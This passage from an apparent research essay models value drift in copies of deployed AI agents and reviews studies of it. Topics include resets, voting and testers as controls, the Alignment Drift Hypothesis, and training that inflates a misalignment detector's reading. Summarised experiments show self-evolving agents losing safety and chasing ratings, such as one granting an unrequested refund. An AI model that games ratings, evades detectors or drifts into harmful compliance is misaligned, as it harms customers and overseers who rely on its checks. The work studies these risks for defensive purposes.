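The choice of reference point matters as much for a partial pull as for a full one. Suppose the operator moves every agent 10% of the way towards the current population mean each day instead of towards the saved copy. The formula from Xiao and colleagues then gives a spread of σ²/(2k − k²), or 5.3, the same as under a pull to the saved copy. But at day 400 the population mean is 40 points from the saved copy under the pull to the mean, compared with 1 point under the pull to the saved copy. Someone who watched only how closely the agents agreed would find the two policies equally good.

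A partial pull erodes useful learning at the same rate as it erodes drift, unless the operator can confine it to values. With k = 0.1, an agent keeps 35% of a one-off lesson after ten days and 4% after thirty. Lessons the agent relearns every day on the job settle at a lasting level, as the push does. For example, an agent would remember where the returns desk is but forget the quirks of a customer who visits once a year.

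### Votes, outliers and testers

An operator can also correct the agents' decisions without changing the agents. Finnveden and colleagues propose giving the same question to many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds and taking the majority answer, which would remove drift that is "effectively random". In the drift model, suppose a copy wrongly approves a refund whenever its score is above 20 points. After 400 days of independent drift alone, 16% of the copies would approve it, but a majority of 11 randomly chosen copies would do so only about 0.4% of the time.

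With the push added, 84% of the copies are above 20 points, and the majority of 11 is now wrong 99.6% of the time. Voting makes the more common answer nearly certain to win, whether or not it is right. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge the same underlying limit in computer hardware. Storing data several times protects against small faults because these are mostly independent, but they point out that nothing stored inside a computer survives a meteor that hits all of it.

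Removing outliers fails against common drift for a related reason. An operator who replaces every agent more than, say, 20 points from the population mean will catch the worst results of independent drift. Under a common push alone, all agents have the same score, so the rule replaces none of them. When both kinds of drift are present, the rule can do harm. At day 400 the mean is 40, so a copy that still scores 0 is as far from the mean as one that scores 80. The operator would replace an agent whose values had not changed and keep those that had drifted with the population.

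Finnveden and colleagues propose a better method for very important decisions, which is to start up a completely reset system and let it judge the case by the original values. A fresh copy scores 0 however far the working agents have drifted. But it still has to learn the facts of the case, and those facts might shift its values, or the summary of them might be slanted. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest starting several fresh copies, giving each a different account of the evidence in a different order, and letting them compare conclusions. This should expose a judgement that depends on the order of the arguments. It would not help much if every account contained the same misleading material, for example if all the accounts came from the shared store.

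A similar problem affects the systems that do the testing. If a tester keeps learning from the same material as the agents, the push moves it too. At day 400 it compares agents at 40 with its own standard of 40, so it detects no drift. Finnveden and colleagues therefore want supervisors that engage less deeply with the inputs than the systems they supervise. They also suggest tools that detect a large change in a system's goals without showing the supervisor what caused it, and they warn that analysing a system's whole mind could corrupt the analyser. The retailer's simplest precaution is to keep the tests and the saved copy out of the learning process.

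### What a reset costs

The retailer does not reset its agents every night because each reset destroys whatever the agent has learned since the last one. Finnveden and colleagues accept that systems cannot act competently in the world if they are all constantly reset. They would reset systems often for tasks that need little context, and otherwise let them run longer under the supervision of systems that have changed less.

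Let c be the cost of relearning after one reset, in the same units as the daily loss from drift, which is the squared distance from the saved copy. A cost of c = 200, for example, is as bad as two days spent 10 points away. Spread over T days, the cost is c/T a day. Under independent drift alone, the total daily loss is

σ²T/2 + c/T

Longer intervals raise the first part and lower the second. The total is smallest when the two are equal, at

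T = √(2c/σ²)

For a push alone, the total is μ²T²/3 + c/T, and it is smallest at

T = (3c/2μ²)^(1/3)

With c = 200, the best interval between resets is 20 days for independent drift alone and 31 days for the push alone. When both are present, it is 18 days, and the average loss is about 21 a day, including 11 from relearning.

If the loss from relearning becomes eight times as large, the best reset interval nearly triples for independent drift but only doubles for a push. Above about c = 2,800, the best interval is shorter for a push than for independent drift. Waiting too long also does more harm under a push, where doubling the best interval raises the total loss by 67%, compared with 25% for independent drift.

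Resetting each agent when its score reaches a threshold works better than resetting on a fixed schedule. In *On Event-Based Sampling for LQG-Optimal Control*, Thelander Andrén, Bernhardsson and colleagues (2017) calculated the gain for a control engineering problem with the same mathematics, in which an error follows a random walk until a measurement returns it to zero. For a single score, the best threshold rule reduces the average squared distance to one third of what a fixed schedule gives with the same number of resets. If each agent is reset when it is 5 points away, resets happen every 25 days on average, and the average squared distance is 4.2, compared with 12.5 for a fixed 25-day schedule.

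The threshold rule's advantage over a fixed schedule shrinks quickly when an agent has many values to watch. Thelander Andrén and colleagues prove that for n equally noisy scores, the fixed schedule is 1 + 2/n times as bad as the best threshold rule, so the advantage falls from a factor of 3 with one value to 1.2 with ten. The total distance across many scores grows at a fairly even pace, so each agent reaches the threshold after about the same number of days and the rule comes close to a schedule. A push alone has the same effect even with one score. Threshold rules also require somebody to test the agents continually, and the comparison leaves out the resources those tests use.

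A fixed c suits an agent that relearns its job in the first few days after a reset. If the agent keeps benefiting from experience for months, each reset destroys more when the interval is longer. Suppose the benefit of learning grows by b for every day since the last reset. The average daily loss is then (σ² − b)T/2 + μ²T²/3. Without a push, it is best to reset constantly if b is below σ² and never if it is above. With a push, resetting eventually becomes worthwhile whatever the value of b, because the loss from the push grows faster than the benefit of learning. For b = 2, this happens after 75 days.

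Some resets might improve performance. Shulman noted that people's productivity varies a lot with tiredness, distraction and boredom, so an employer of emulations could save one at its best moment and use a fresh copy for each short task. This benefit depends on how human brains work and may not carry over to a coding agent that gets better with experience. For longer work, Finnveden and colleagues suggest a way to lower c directly. Developers would experiment to find the smallest change that gives a trusted system a needed skill, test the result thoroughly, and make it the new reset state. This keeps selected learning and discards the rest, but it works only if the tests can detect drift that came along with the skill.

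Resets may also harm the agents themselves. Shulman imagined emulations that would consent to deletion because they cared about their shared aims, or because they regarded a nearly identical copy as a continuation of themselves. *AGI and Lock-in* is more cautious, describing frequent resets as a severe ethical problem if applied to human minds and noting that AI systems could also be moral patients, beings whose interests count in their own right. Finnveden and colleagues think it may well be possible to design systems that resets do not harm, but they leave the question open.

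Resets also have a political drawback, which both works recognise. A reset blocks changes that come from reflection and better information as well as those caused by accident or pressure. Shulman observed that a government staffed by regularly refreshed copies could use them to uphold a liberal democratic constitution or to run a permanent totalitarian state.

### The corrections compared

The table shows each kind of drift acting alone, on day 400 just before any correction due that day. The entries for independent drift are standard deviations of one agent's score. Those for the push are distances of the population mean from the saved copy, and those for common shocks (with γ = 0.5) are standard deviations of that mean.

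| Correction | Independent drift | Common push | Common shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 (σ√t) | 40 (μt) | 10 (γ√t) |
| Reset to the saved copy every 25 days | 5 (σ√T) | 2.5 (μT) | 2.5 (γ√T) |
| Partial pull to the saved copy, k = 0.1 | 2.3 (σ/√(2k − k²)) | 1 (μ/k) | 1.1 (γ/√(2k − k²)) |
| Re-aggregation every 25 days, or reset to the latest merged version | 5.4, falling to 2 (σ√(t/N)) after the merge | 40 | 10 |
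| Partial pull to the population mean, k = 0.1 | 3.0 | 40 | 10 |
| Replacing agents more than 20 points from the mean | No agent stays more than 20 points from the mean | 40 | 10 |

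## Whether separate random changes really have no direction

The drift model assumes that each agent's own random changes average to zero, which is why merging worked so well against independent drift. Real agents may not fit this assumption. Random changes can make every agent behave worse even when the changes average to zero, and copies of one model may change in the same direction whenever they learn.

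### Drift in many values at once

Suppose an agent has d values, each with its own score, and every score takes an unrelated random step with variance σ² each day. The squared distance from the saved copy is the sum of the d squared scores, so its expected value is

dσ²t

With d = 100, σ = 0.1 and t = 100, each score is typically 1 unit from where it started, but the agent as a whole is about 10 units away. Averaging 100 agents divides the expected squared distance by 100, so their average is about 1 unit away.

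With a single value, 38% of agents end up within half the typical distance from the saved copy by chance. With 100 values, large and small changes average out in the total distance, so about 95% of agents are between 8.6 and 11.4 units away, and practically none are within 5.

If an agent's behaviour gets worse with the square of its distance from some ideal set of values, the expected loss grows by dσ² a day for every agent. This holds even if the saved copy was imperfect. Suppose the saved copy is 5 units from the ideal. After one day of random changes, about 16% of agents are closer to the ideal than the saved copy is, but by day 100 practically none are, because only movement along the line towards the ideal can bring an agent closer, and movement in the other 99 directions adds distance.

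An observer who scored only overall behaviour would see all the agents getting worse together and might suspect that something was pushing them in the same direction. But merging these agents would repair nearly all the damage, because the merged agent is only 1 unit from the saved copy.

Real models seem to tolerate random changes up to a point and then fail abruptly. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, added random changes to the weights of four open models and gave them 80 harmful requests. The models kept refusing while the changes were small, but refusals dropped off sharply once the changes passed a certain size. Peng and colleagues call the safe region around the original weights a "safety basin". Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found similar basins for mathematics, coding and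 general knowledge, and the basins were wider in larger models.

A basin would make independently drifting agents fail at about the same time. In the example with 100 values, if the basin's edge is 10 units out, about 1.5% of agents are outside it on day 75, half on day 100 and 96% on day 130. The operator would lose most of the early warning that independent drift gives when there is only one value.

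However, learning does not move the weights in random directions. Chen and colleagues also searched for the worst direction and found that even a small step along it destroyed every ability they tested. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, fell between these extremes. Data similar to the model's original training gave a basin much like the random one, a different instruction dataset gave a narrower basin, and ten steps on harmful examples destroyed safety but left other skills intact. *AsFT* (2025) also reports that a model tolerates much larger changes along the direction of its original safety training than along harmful directions. How long an agent stays safe therefore depends on both what it learns and how much.

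### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

*Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, 2025) examines a stronger claim, which it calls the Alignment Drift Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that an AI system that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for alignment with fixed and unreliable tests.

Clymer and colleagues argue by analogy with entropy that chaotic changes to an aligned system's weights or memory should tend to disrupt its alignment. The heat of a warm pot in a cold room is in a very specific arrangement, and the random motion of molecules spreads it out. An aligned system is also in a specific arrangement. A burner can keep the pot warm until the gas runs out, and they suggest that selecting against a fixed test may similarly work only for a limited time. Language models trained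 for too long against a fixed reward model learn to exploit its flaws, which is why researchers limit the number of training steps.

Clymer and colleagues then raise an objection to their own argument. Developers will correct an agent that becomes visibly strange, so a drifting agent avoids correction only if it ends up misaligned but still competent and able to pass the tests. That combination is also a specific arrangement, and the analogy with entropy doesn't explain why an agent should leave one specific arrangement for another.

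The hypothesis therefore needs some asymmetry between the two, and the "counting argument" offers one. It makes three claims:

- Covertly misaligned models take up far more of the space of possible weights than aligned models that perform equally well.
- Paths along which performance stays good connect the aligned and misaligned regions. Otherwise training would push a drifting model back.
- After many training steps, models tend to end up in the larger regions, wherever they started.

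Clymer and colleagues know of no tests of these claims. The basin experiments offer little support for the first two, since random changes large enough to matter made models fail simple tests of refusal or skill, which a developer would notice. Covert misalignment would have to lie in directions that random sampling rarely finds.

The other evidence is mixed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, had no training in honesty or harmlessness, yet its written reasoning looks mostly benign. Clymer and colleagues fine-tuned two models on neutral instructions and tested whether they would choose illegal, power-seeking actions in email scenarios. Llama-3-70B hardly changed, while GPT-4o-mini became more misaligned and then less so. Clymer and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is "probably false" for the language-model agents of late 2025, but that it might fit more capable systems better. Redwood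 Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes dangerous motivations that spread during deployment as a greater concern.

### Two toy models of drift and detection

Clymer and colleagues built two toy models to explore how fast misalignment might accumulate if the hypothesis were true. The first simulates a population of 10,000 agents that all start aligned. Each agent has its own probability of becoming misaligned at each step, and each is either detectable or undetectable. At every step, developers remove all the misaligned agents they can detect. New aligned agents replace them, taking their drift probability and detectability from values present in the current population.

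Alignment in this population falls with the logarithm of the number of steps. The agents that drift quickly soon become misaligned, and developers remove the detectable ones. By step 100, most of the remaining aligned agents are ones that take more than 100 steps to drift. If about 1 in t of them drifts at step t, the losses add up to roughly log t. Each doubling of the number of steps then lowers alignment by about the same amount. If a doubling lowers alignment by 5 percentage points, it falls 15 points between steps 10 and 80, and 50 points between steps 10 and 10,240.

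How quickly drift slows depends heavily on the starting population. In the main simulation, many agents had drift probabilities near zero, so these agents soon dominated. When Clymer and colleagues started with fewer such agents, much more undetectable misalignment built up before drift slowed.

The model assumes that agents never drift back into alignment by chance, that detectability never changes, and that developers replace only the agents they catch. If the saved copy is sound, the retailer's scheduled resets would work better here because they also replace undetectable agents.

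The second toy model represents a single AI system in training. It has four adjustable numbers: capability, alignment, and the bias and variance of a misalignment detector. Training rewards capability and the alignment that the detector reports. Occasionally it penalises alignment slightly, to represent data that happens to make the system less aligned. The detector's report is the sum of alignment and bias, multiplied by random noise and capped at 1. With a bias of 10 points, a system that is 80% aligned appears 90% aligned.

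Gradient descent, which adjusts each number in whatever direction improves the training score, steadily increases the bias. One cause is noise, which sometimes lowers the report below 1 even for a perfectly aligned system. A higher bias prevents this. The bias also increases without noise. Suppose a nudge lowers alignment from 1 to 0.98. Raising alignment and raising bias improve the report equally, so training raises both by 0.01. The detector reports 1 again, but true alignment is only 0.99. Repeated nudges and corrections gradually lower alignment while the report stays high.

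This result depends on training being able to change the detector's reading without penalty. When Clymer and colleagues added a small penalty for bias, alignment no longer fell to zero. They suggest that real systems may face such a penalty, because fooling a lie detector could damage internal representations that the systems also need for tasks such as writing code.

Both toy models assume the direction of drift. In one, agents can only become misaligned, and in the other, the random nudges only reduce alignment. The models help to show how fast drift could outrun detection, but they cannot show whether isolated agents would drift in the same direction. A commenter on the post suggested that if further training broke an agent's alignment training, the agent would by default return towards the behaviour of its base model, the version from before alignment training. Copies of one model share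 a base model, so they would all drift towards the same behaviour.

### How separate learners can share a destination

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved more generally that chains of learners can start differently and still converge to the same distribution of rules. In each chain, a learner sees examples produced by the previous learner, infers the rule behind them, and produces examples for the next. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability for each possible rule, and updates it using the examples. If each learner then picks a rule at random according to its updated probabilities, the chance that a learner holds a given rule converges over many generations to that rule's prior probability, wherever the chain began.

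The retailer could set up such chains by replacing each of its 100 copies with a fresh one every month. Each fresh copy sees one refund decision by its predecessor and infers from it whether company policy is generous or strict. Before seeing the decision, it considers a generous policy 60% likely. The two policies lead to the same decision in half of all cases, and copies make mistakes in 5% of cases. Griffiths and Kalish use the same numbers for two invented languages.

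With these numbers, a strict copy's successor is generous 36% of the time, and a generous copy's successor is strict 24% of the time. The table gives the expected number of generous copies among the 100 chains.

| | Start | After 1 handover | After 2 | After 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All start strict | 0 | 36 | 50 | 56 | 60 |
| All start generous | 100 | 76 | 66 | 63 | 60 |
| All start strict, each copy adopts the likelier policy | 0 | 53 | 76 | 87 | 95 |

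Once 60 chains are generous, about 14 switch each way every month, so the number stays the same. The population mean has moved from fully strict to mostly generous without any contact between chains. The chains have also spread apart, from identical to a 60–40 split. A shared prior can therefore move the mean and increase the spread at the same time.

In the last row, each copy adopts whichever policy seems more likely instead of picking at random, and a prior of only 60% leads to 95% generous copies. Any prior between 50% and 95% gives the same result in this example, so a leaning too small to notice in one copy could decide the outcome for nearly all of them.

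Griffiths and Kalish treat the prior as a summary of everything that makes one rule easier to adopt than another, so it need not be an explicit belief. For copies of a language model, much of the prior comes from shared training. An agent that repeatedly rewrites its own notes is rather like a chain, since in each session it interprets what it wrote in an earlier one.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) describes the predicted movement as being towards what learners expect and away from the evidence. The proof assumes that all learners have the same prior and that each learns only from its predecessor. Deployed agents also learn from customers and written policies, which could move them in a different direction.

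### Language models passing text along chains

When language models pass text along a chain, the text does seem to drift toward particular outcomes. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave a model a human-written text, passed its output to a fresh instance of the same model, and repeated this for 50 steps. They ran five chains for each combination of six models, 20 starting texts and three tasks (rephrasing the text, taking inspiration from it, and continuing it), for a total of 1,800 chains.

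To find a destination, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a property of the final text, such as toxicity, from its value in the starting text:

final = I + s × initial

If the slope s is between −1 and 1, repeating the 50-step process leads to a resting value of I/(1 − s), called an attractor, where I is the intercept. The attractor's strength is 1 − s. For example, an intercept of 0.3 and a slope of 0.4 give an attractor at 0.5 with strength 0.6.

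This is the partial pull from the drift model, with 1 − s in place of k and I in place of μ. But no operator applies this pull, and the resting point it leads to depends on the model and the task and may differ from the saved copy's values.

Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, task and property. Toxicity quickly fell almost to zero, so a shared destination can be desirable. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it, which suggests that agents with looser instructions may drift towards their shared destination faster. The destinations also differed between models, as texts grew shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o-mini.

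Results after one step often predicted long-run results poorly. In one task, Mistral-7B produced less toxic text than Llama3-8B at first, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's text was much less toxic. Perez and colleagues measured the texts and not the models' values, so the experiment shows only that the texts produced by copies of a model can move in the same direction, not whether the copies' values do too.

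Guo, Wu and Yiu extended the method to training in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026). They fine-tuned two models on 50,000 passages, had the resulting models write the next 50,000, and continued for ten generations, with five runs for each condition. One measure scored how systematically sentence structure matched meaning. When the chain started from ordinary text, this score rose to 0.47 by generation 3 and fell to 0.31 by generation 10. Starting from artificially regular text led to nearly the same result, with the score going from 0.52 to 0.33.

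Guo and colleagues restarted every generation from the same base model, so changes accumulated in the text each generation passed on rather than in the weights. The same could happen to a retailer that reset its agents' weights every month but trained the fresh copies on old transcripts. In the experiment, keeping the 70% of passages that did best on tests such as question answering preserved the link between structure and meaning, but keeping a random 70% did not.

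### Isolated lines in biology

Biologists have measured a similar pattern, in which the spread grows and the mean shifts. In a mutation-accumulation experiment, they divide an inbred strain into many separate lines and breed each new generation from one or two randomly chosen parents. This weakens natural selection, so most harmful mutations persist.

In *Invariance (?) of Mutational Parameters for Relative Fitness Over 400 Generations*, Matsuba, Lewis and colleagues (2012) took ten lines of a small worm, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, that had accumulated mutations for 250 generations. They divided each line into 48 sublines and bred these for another 150 generations. They also froze worms from the ten original lines to thaw later for comparison. Mean fitness, a measure based on survival and reproduction, fell by 0.115% a generation, or about 17% over the 150 generations. The sublines also diverged,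 until the standard deviation between them was about 30% of their mean.

Matsuba and colleagues measured the two trends separately. For the mean, they compared the average fitness of the sublines with that of the thawed ancestors. For the spread, they estimated the variance between sublines, after accounting for differences between worms in the same subline, and checked whether groups of thawed ancestors varied in the same way.

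The same mutations produce both trends. If U mutations occur per generation and each changes fitness by an amount a, mean fitness changes by Ua per generation, while the variance grows in proportion to Ua². If helpful and harmful mutations balanced out, only the variance would change. In these worms, harmful mutations dominate. Matsuba and colleagues estimate that a mutation affecting fitness occurs roughly once every 45 generations and reduces fitness by about 6%. Their method treats all mutations as equally harmful, so it underestimates how often they occur and overestimates how much harm each one does.

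In the drift model, the push and the independent changes cause equal loss at t = σ²/μ², which is roughly 450 generations using the worms' figures. The experiment ran for 150 generations, so differences between sublines were larger than the fall in the mean, and a biologist who followed a single subline could easily have missed the trend.

The thawed ancestors need careful testing as well. One line appeared to have gained 47% in fitness, but when Matsuba and colleagues retested it with twice as many ancestor groups, they measured a 3% loss. The ancestors had probably been in poor condition during the first test.

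Chebib, Jonas and colleagues (2024) show in *An estimate of fitness reduction from mutation accumulation in a mammal* that a trend can mislead without such a comparison. They bred 55 lines of mice for 21 generations, and the average litter size rose by 13.5%. But the lines' litters were 3.6% smaller than those of control mice, which came from embryos frozen near the start and were raised at the same time as the later generations. The uncertainty range for this difference includes zero. Better conditions had apparently raised litter sizes for all the mice and hidden any harm from mutations. The retailer faces the same problem if it compares this month's refund rate with last year's instead of running the saved copy on this month's cases.

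How much fitness declines can depend on the ancestor. In *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, researchers bred 24 separate lineages from each of two virus types for about 25 generations. Mean fitness fell and variance rose in both types, but both changes were larger in one.

A little selection can prevent much of the decline. Chebib and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the loss of fitness almost disappeared in populations of ten worms, because selection quickly removed the most harmful mutations. An operator might get a similar benefit by replacing the worst-behaved copies, if tests can identify them.

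The parallel with AI agents is limited because mutations are accidents in copying, while agents change in response to rewards and experience, which may improve them. Fitness is also closer to an agent's overall quality of behaviour than to any one value. The experiments show that a steady trend in the mean can occur despite isolation and random change, but they give no basis for predicting the size or direction of any such trend in AI agents.

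### What separation cannot remove

A small change to the drift model adds a shared leaning. Suppose each of 100 isolated copies moves 1% of the remaining distance towards a score of 30 every day, on top of its independent changes (σ = 1). The population mean reaches 19 by day 100 and 29.5 by day 400. The standard deviation between copies settles at about 7 points, compared with 20 at day 400 under independent changes alone.

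Isolating the copies from one another cannot remove this movement, because it comes from their shared origin. It counts as common drift, and only the copies' scatter around the shared path is independent drift.

Merging the copies on day 400 would produce an agent at about 29.5, while resetting them every 25 days would keep the mean below 7. Using several base models might help if their resting points lie on different sides of the saved copy's values. But the resting points could also all lie on the same side, since developers often train on similar data.

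Before release, an operator could test for a shared direction of drift by letting several isolated copies learn from different simulated customers and checking whether their scores move the same way. The test might not have to run as long as the deployment. Perez and colleagues estimated attractors from only the first ten steps of their chains, and the estimates matched the texts at step 50 reasonably well.

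## Experiments on agents that learn alone

The most direct test of the drift model would be to start 100 copies of one agent, let each learn from its own customers, and score them all on the same cases every month. So far, most researchers have only let one copy of each model learn once and compared it with the original, which shows the direction that copy moved but not how much copies would differ from each other. The evidence for a common direction comes mainly from different models that changed in similar ways after learning in different ways.

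### Training on harmless tasks

Shao and colleagues ran the widest set of before-and-after comparisons, covering weights, memory, tools and workflows. For weights, they tested four open models before and after Absolute Zero, a method in which a model invents coding problems, solves them, and learns from whether its solutions run correctly. Before this training, the models gave safe replies 64–71% of the time on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. Afterwards, each model's rate was 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points lower. All four also did worse on two other sets of harmful requests. In the two models built for coding, the refusal rate for requests to write malicious code fell from 31.3% to 0.6% and from 32.5% to 5.0%.

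These results come from one trained version of each model, published by the Absolute Zero team. Shao and colleagues also repeated the training on the two smaller models for 200 steps, testing safety every ten steps. Safety declined gradually in both. Each of these two models has therefore become less safe in two training runs, but the smoothed curves in the paper don't show how much repeated runs of one model differ.

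*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) found a very regular decline in refusal rates in models from three families under two methods of self-improvement. The rates started at 96–99%, fell by 15–20 points in the first 200 steps, and levelled off at around 70–75% by step 500, a total drop of about 25 points. An influence common to all the models would produce this pattern, although the final range of roughly five points is between different models, not copies of one model.

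A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests can hardly improve, so even random damage would lower its score every time, as in the earlier example with 100 values. The Absolute Zero models' scores had room to rise or fall, so their uniform decline is better evidence that the models drifted in a shared direction.

SEAgent, an agent that learns to operate a computer by practising on its recent failures, changed less uniformly. Shao and colleagues tested it on 140 risky tasks in ten categories. The share it completed unsafely rose from 39.5% to 55.3% overall, and from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites, but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% in the category built around CAPTCHAs (puzzles that keep bots out of websites). Each category has so few tasks that a handful of cases can change its percentage a lot, but one training run can apparently shift different values in opposite directions.

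### Why harmless training weakens safety

Shao and colleagues inspected the problems and solutions that one Absolute Zero model had generated for itself and found only ordinary coding tasks. This fits a 2023 finding by Qi and colleagues that fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken a model's safety training. A common explanation is that safety training is shallow and added late, so further training towards another goal easily overwrites it.

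Shao and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the data from the effect of the training method. They collected the problems the model had solved correctly and fine-tuned the original model to imitate those solutions. Its safe rate on HarmBench fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, whereas it fell only to 63.5% under Absolute Zero. They suggest that pressure to perform well might be the main cause of the decline. The experiment is rather weak support for that, because both methods reward solving the problems. It does show that harmless data can lower safety under both methods, and that the size of the drop depends on the method.

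It is less clear whether different kinds of harmless data shift a model in the same direction. Training on coding problems, planning tasks and computer-use practice lowered safety in each case, but each kind of data was used to train a different model. Clymer and colleagues also found that some harmless training did little damage to Llama-3-70B. Together, these results suggest that harmless training shifts models in a shared direction, but by an amount that varies a good deal with the model and data.

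### Harmless experience in memory

An agent's safety can also decline while its weights stay frozen. Shao and colleagues gave a large coding model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, three rounds of practice on 50 real software problems and let it write down strategies that had worked. They then gave it 160 requests for malicious code, with the strategies in its context. Refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and harmful compliance rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent neither refused nor complied successfully. Its success rate on the software problems rose from 46% to 60%, so an operator who tracked only performance would have seen an improvement.

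The previous experiment followed one agent with one history. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea with seven models in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. The web agents practised on harmless browsing tasks, and the household agents on harmless chores in a simulated home. Each agent could then retrieve its three most relevant memories when it faced harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded before and after the agents gained experience.

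| Model | BrowserART (browser) | Agent-SafetyBench (web) | SafeAgentBench (household) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
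| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

All 21 rates started above zero and could have fallen, but all of them rose. On BrowserART, they rose by about 12 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 3 points between models. The table gives a single figure for each model, so it can't show how much two copies of GPT-4o would differ after separate histories.

A second experiment in the same paper comes closer to a repeat. The figures above come from a memory that Zhao and colleagues built in advance and then froze, but they also tested a different memory system that kept adding entries as the agent worked. Five models have published results under both systems. After harmless experience, each model's final rates under the two systems differed by only 1 to 3 points on BrowserART and by at most about 4 points on SafeAgentBench. Under the growing memory, harmful compliance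 rose early, and no model returned to its starting level. Harmful compliance rose further in runs of more than 800 steps.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether longer prompts alone could explain the change by replacing the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then complied with 38% of BrowserART's harmful requests, compared with 37% at the start and 51% with memories, so the content of the memories mattered. Retrieving more memories at once made the agents less safe, even though each memory was harmless.

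To find out why, the researchers read cases in which adding memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the memories responsible described how to do things. Some were general routines, such as opening something and placing an object inside, and others were steps that become dangerous in the wrong setting, such as lighting a fire. In a smaller group of cases, the memory had only helped the agent format its actions correctly, so it could complete a harmful task that it had previously bungled. These cases, which are gains in skill and not value drift, made up 5% of GPT-4o's failures on BrowserART but 39% of Claude's on SafeAgentBench.

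Harmless tasks rarely call for a refusal, so a memory built from them consists almost entirely of examples of complying. This would push every copy toward compliance, even without contact between them. Different experience can push the other way. When Zhao and colleagues added memories of refusing harmful tasks, harmful compliance rose much less, but the agents also began to refuse harmless requests. Adding memories of successfully carrying out harmful tasks made the agents less safe. The retailer's copies would therefore drift apart if some met many fraudsters and others met none, while their average behavior would depend on the usual mix of customers.

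### Learning to chase ratings

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues tested whether agents would copy whatever had earned good ratings. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case came with six invented past interactions, three successful and three failed, in which a bad shortcut had earned the better ratings. Seven leading models then handled a new request.

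The models took the shortcut in 71.8% of cases on average when they had the memories, and none behaved unsafely without them. One service agent, asked only about the exchange policy, issued a refund. The models differed widely. In one of three rounds of testing, the judge model marked 39 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40 responses as unsafe, but only 14 of GPT-5's. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 took no shortcuts in finance, probably because requests to do things such as steal from a grandmother triggered their safety training.

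The three rounds repeated only the tests, not the learning, because every model read the same handwritten memories. The experiment therefore shows how models respond to a push the researchers built in, but not how often real customers would give them such a push.

Shao and colleagues also let a customer-service agent build its own memory over 100 simulated conversations, testing it on ten requests after every ten conversations. Its behaviour was stable until conversation 60, when its safety dropped sharply. The logs showed that the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating some time after conversation 50. From then on, it associated refunds with good ratings.

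Similar lucky refunds would probably move other copies of the agent the same way, since customers rarely give top marks for a refusal. Customers' preferences therefore determine what each copy learns, although when it learns this depends on chance.

This kind of drift could mislead an observer. Suppose each of the retailer's 100 isolated copies has a 2% chance per round of learning the lesson, which raises its refund rate from 10% to 60%. (The figures are invented.)

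| | Copies that have learned it | Population mean | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 5 | 10% | 15% | 15 points |
| Round 34 | 50% | 35% | 25 points |
| Round 100 | 87% | 53% | 17 points |

At first the copies grow much further apart while their average shifts only a little by comparison, which resembles independent drift. Later the differences shrink as the remaining copies catch up, and eventually every copy pays refunds in 60% of cases.

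### Tools, workflows and attempted repairs

The tests of tools don't compare the agent with an earlier version of itself, so they measure weaknesses more than drift. Shao and colleagues had eight models build a tool for a harmless task and then reuse it where security mattered. On average, 65.5% of these attempts were unsafe. The models were also poor at spotting malicious code hidden in public software projects, and even the best of the six tested refused to turn such projects into tools only 7.28% of the time. Because every model had these weaknesses, copies that make or collect their own tools may well acquire similar faults.

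An automatic optimiser spent 20 rounds redesigning an agent's workflow for coding problems. The agent's score on the coding test rose from 81.6% to 93.3%, while its refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The winning design generated three answers and picked one, which seems harmless, but it could favour a more detailed answer, which for a malicious request may also be more harmful. This was one optimisation run, so it is not evidence of whether other runs would settle on the same design.

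Shao and colleagues then tried some simple repairs. They fine-tuned one self-trained model on 1,000 pairs of examples that favoured safe replies. They instructed agents with memories to treat those memories as references, not rules, and they added an instruction to avoid unsafe answers at the step where an answer was picked.

| Measure | Before learning | After learning | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
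| Self-trained model, safe replies | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Coding memory, refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Coding memory, harmful compliance | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Memory of ratings, unsafe choices | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Redesigned workflow, refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Redesigned workflow, harmful compliance | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

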